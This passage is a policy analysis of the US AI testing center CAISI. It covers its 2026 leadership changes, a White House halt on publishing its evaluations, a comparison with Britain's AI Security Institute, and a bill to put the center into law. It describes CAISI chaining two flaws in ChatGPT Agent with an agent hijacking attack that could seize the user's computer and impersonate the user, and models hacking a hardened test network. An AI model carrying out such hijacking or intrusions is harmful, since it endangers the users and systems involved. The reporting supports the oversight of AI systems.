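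DeepSeek had no agreement with CAISI and does not appear to have announced any change in response. The report was meant mainly for American buyers, and no figures show whether any of them switched. CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026.

### A flaw that OpenAI fixed

The clearest case of a developer acting on the center's work involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer on a person's behalf. In 2025 CAISI's engineers found two previously unknown security flaws in it. At first they thought the product's other defenses made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and this combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem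 within one business day of hearing about it.

This is better evidence of uptake than anything available for the AI RMF, because a specific change soon followed a specific finding. However, OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaw and would probably have done the same for any competent outsider who reported it. The center contributed the skill to find the flaw and a working relationship with the company.

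CAISI's written guidance is at an earlier stage. In early 2026 it released draft guidelines on automated testing of AI models (NIST AI 800-2), meant to help evaluators produce valid, transparent and reproducible results. It took comments until March 31. It has also published on statistical methods for evaluations and on monitoring models after release. Its request for information about securing AI agents drew about 400 submissions, and it planned guidelines on that subject. No one has yet measured whether these documents have changed how anyone tests models.

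### The upheaval of 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, then pushed him out after four days. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military use of its models.

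The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Burns's removal illustrates a difficulty for any such agency. Most people who understand the newest models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, and any of those companies may fall out with the government.

On June 2, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary,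 and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had signed agreements to do very similar work four weeks earlier. The three lead agencies must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May gave Commerce no such role.

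A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISI was to keep testing models for other agencies. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

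The center's work soon played a part in a dispute over export controls. In June Lutnick imposed controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Fall held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The researchers may well have reached that conclusion, but people outside the government heard it only from Anthropic, whose safeguards were at issue.

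Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role, wanted the agency to work with CAISI, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. His argument is useful because he belongs to the president's party and favors a larger security role for the government.

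Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department said it expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by early November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

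On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

### Does closeness to the White House help or hurt?

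Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, or politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight.

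The White House published its instruction to remove topics from the AI RMF, but an informal request to a tester leaves no public record. If CAISI decides not to test a model, or describes a result more gently, outsiders cannot know whether its staff or the White House made that choice.

Supporters reply that independence does little for an office that everyone ignores. The president's June order, for example, gave the testing of powerful models to agencies with more influence. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross disagreed that month over who should lead the response to AI. A small center inside NIST, without a permanent director, had little chance of winning such a dispute. Reporting to the White House could get the center's findings to decision-makers and might bring it more money. Kratsios has told Congress that the center could benefit from more resources,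 FedScoop reported.

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model found and exploited a flaw could help attackers, and a classified process lets testers use information they could not publish.

So far there is little public evidence that the new reporting arrangement has brought benefits. The administration had asked for a larger 2027 budget before the arrangement began, and the center still had no permanent director when the arrangement became known. There is also little evidence of interference, since nobody has reported that an official changed a result. But the loss of published work is already certain, and secrecy does not require the center to stop publishing entirely. It could leave out dangerous details and still publish its conclusions, as its British counterpart does.

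### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began in the same month as the American center, with the same name and a similar purpose. It also dropped "Safety" from its title in 2025. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
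| Annual funding | About $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | Enough money for about 28 technical employees, by IFP's cost estimate | Has advertised a technical staff of more than 100 |
| Pay for technical staff | $143,913 or $169,279 for most new hires planned for 2027 | Has advertised £65,000 to £145,000, or very roughly $85,000 to $190,000 |
| Access to models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
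| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Evaluations of new models | Not published since June 2026 | Still published in December 2026 |

Pay explains little of the difference. Britain supplements the civil service salaries of the institute's specialists with an allowance that can more than double the base pay of the most senior. But the institute's advertised pay range still overlaps with what NIST plans to offer, and both are far below what the leading companies pay. The extra money mostly goes to hiring more people, and to the time and computing power needed to build elaborate tests.

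The institute's report of December 1, 2026, on two OpenAI models shows what such a team can produce. For its hardest test of hacking ability, the institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without help in every completed run, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

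The institute disclosed that the models' task was easier because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against an alert security team, but stronger evidence of their progress, because the earlier model failed. The institute concluded that its findings supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. CAISI can no longer offer the public this kind of outside check on a developer's judgment.

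Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they don't have the network or the model versions without safeguards. They have to trust the institute, as they do NIST when it tests face recognition on sealed photos. The institute reported its own mistake, which is a reason to trust it.

The British experience also casts doubt on one of IFP's cost assumptions. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free staff for other work. But a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. If tests of hacking ability last only months, a government has to keep paying people to build new ones, and $84 million may be too little. IFP notes that the United States would spend $850 million on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does.

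The institute's funding gives it no authority over developers, who could refuse it access at any time, just as they could refuse CAISI. Both bodies rely on companies wanting to be on good terms with a government. In theory, the American center should have the advantage, because most of the leading companies are American.

### What $10 million bought

CAISI has done a good deal for its size, and more technical work per dollar than most government offices. It has signed agreements with five leading American developers, completed more than 40 evaluations, developed a hijacking test that others can reuse, and helped get at least one flaw fixed in a widely used product.

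CAISI's work did not leave the government ready for the models of 2026. IFP argues that Mythos and GPT-5.5 caught federal agencies largely unprepared despite more than a year of warning. The White House had to assemble a task force in days, and CISA, which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. More staff at CAISI might have produced better forecasts and briefings, but they could not have made other agencies act on them or made a company share its model more widely.

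More money would not have prevented the events of 2026 either. Burns lost his job because of a decision made above the center, and officials outside its parent department halted publication. A center with 200 employees would have been just as easy to silence. Being part of NIST, which has long been known for neutral measurement, gave the center credibility with companies but did not protect it from the White House.

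### Obernolte's bill

The Commerce Department set up CAISI, and Congress has not yet established it in law. On June 18, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) to do that. Three other Republicans and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, joined him, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week after its introduction, the day before Budd sent his letter.

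The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is twice what Congress provided for 2026, but less than the $28 million the president requested for 2027 or IFP's estimate for a limited center. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised the amount to $100 million, Roll Call reported. Babin, the committee's chairman, told members that the right sum might be even higher. An authorization only sets a target, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much the center gets.

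The cap on expert hires may matter as much as total funding. The bill would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. At IFP's average cost, those 15 would be roughly a quarter of the 57 or so people that $20 million could support, but only about one in 20 of the roughly 285 that $100 million could support. His other withdrawn amendment would have lifted the cap. Kratsios told a House hearing that experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector, which suggests that the center would use all 15 places.

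A second, more generous proposal is the draft of a wider AI law that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released two days after the June 2 order. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, FedScoop reported, and let the center pay experts more than the normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The two later introduced the part on independent audits and transparency reports for large developers as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The full draft is more contentious than H.R. 9363 because it would override many state AI laws.

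H.R. 9363 would address some of the problems of 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to name a director for the center within three months of enactment. The center would also report to two congressional committees every year on its budget, its goals and the talent it lacks, so lawmakers would learn of problems without relying on anonymous officials.

The bill would do less about the halt to publication. Authority over publishing evaluations would give the director a legal basis for resisting an order from elsewhere in the government. But the bill would not require publication, and a director who could lose the job within days, as Burns did, might not resist for long.

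Like the committee's other AI bills, H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by mid-September. If it lapses in January, the center will continue on annual appropriations, and the administration will be able to change its name, mission and publication policy without asking Congress.
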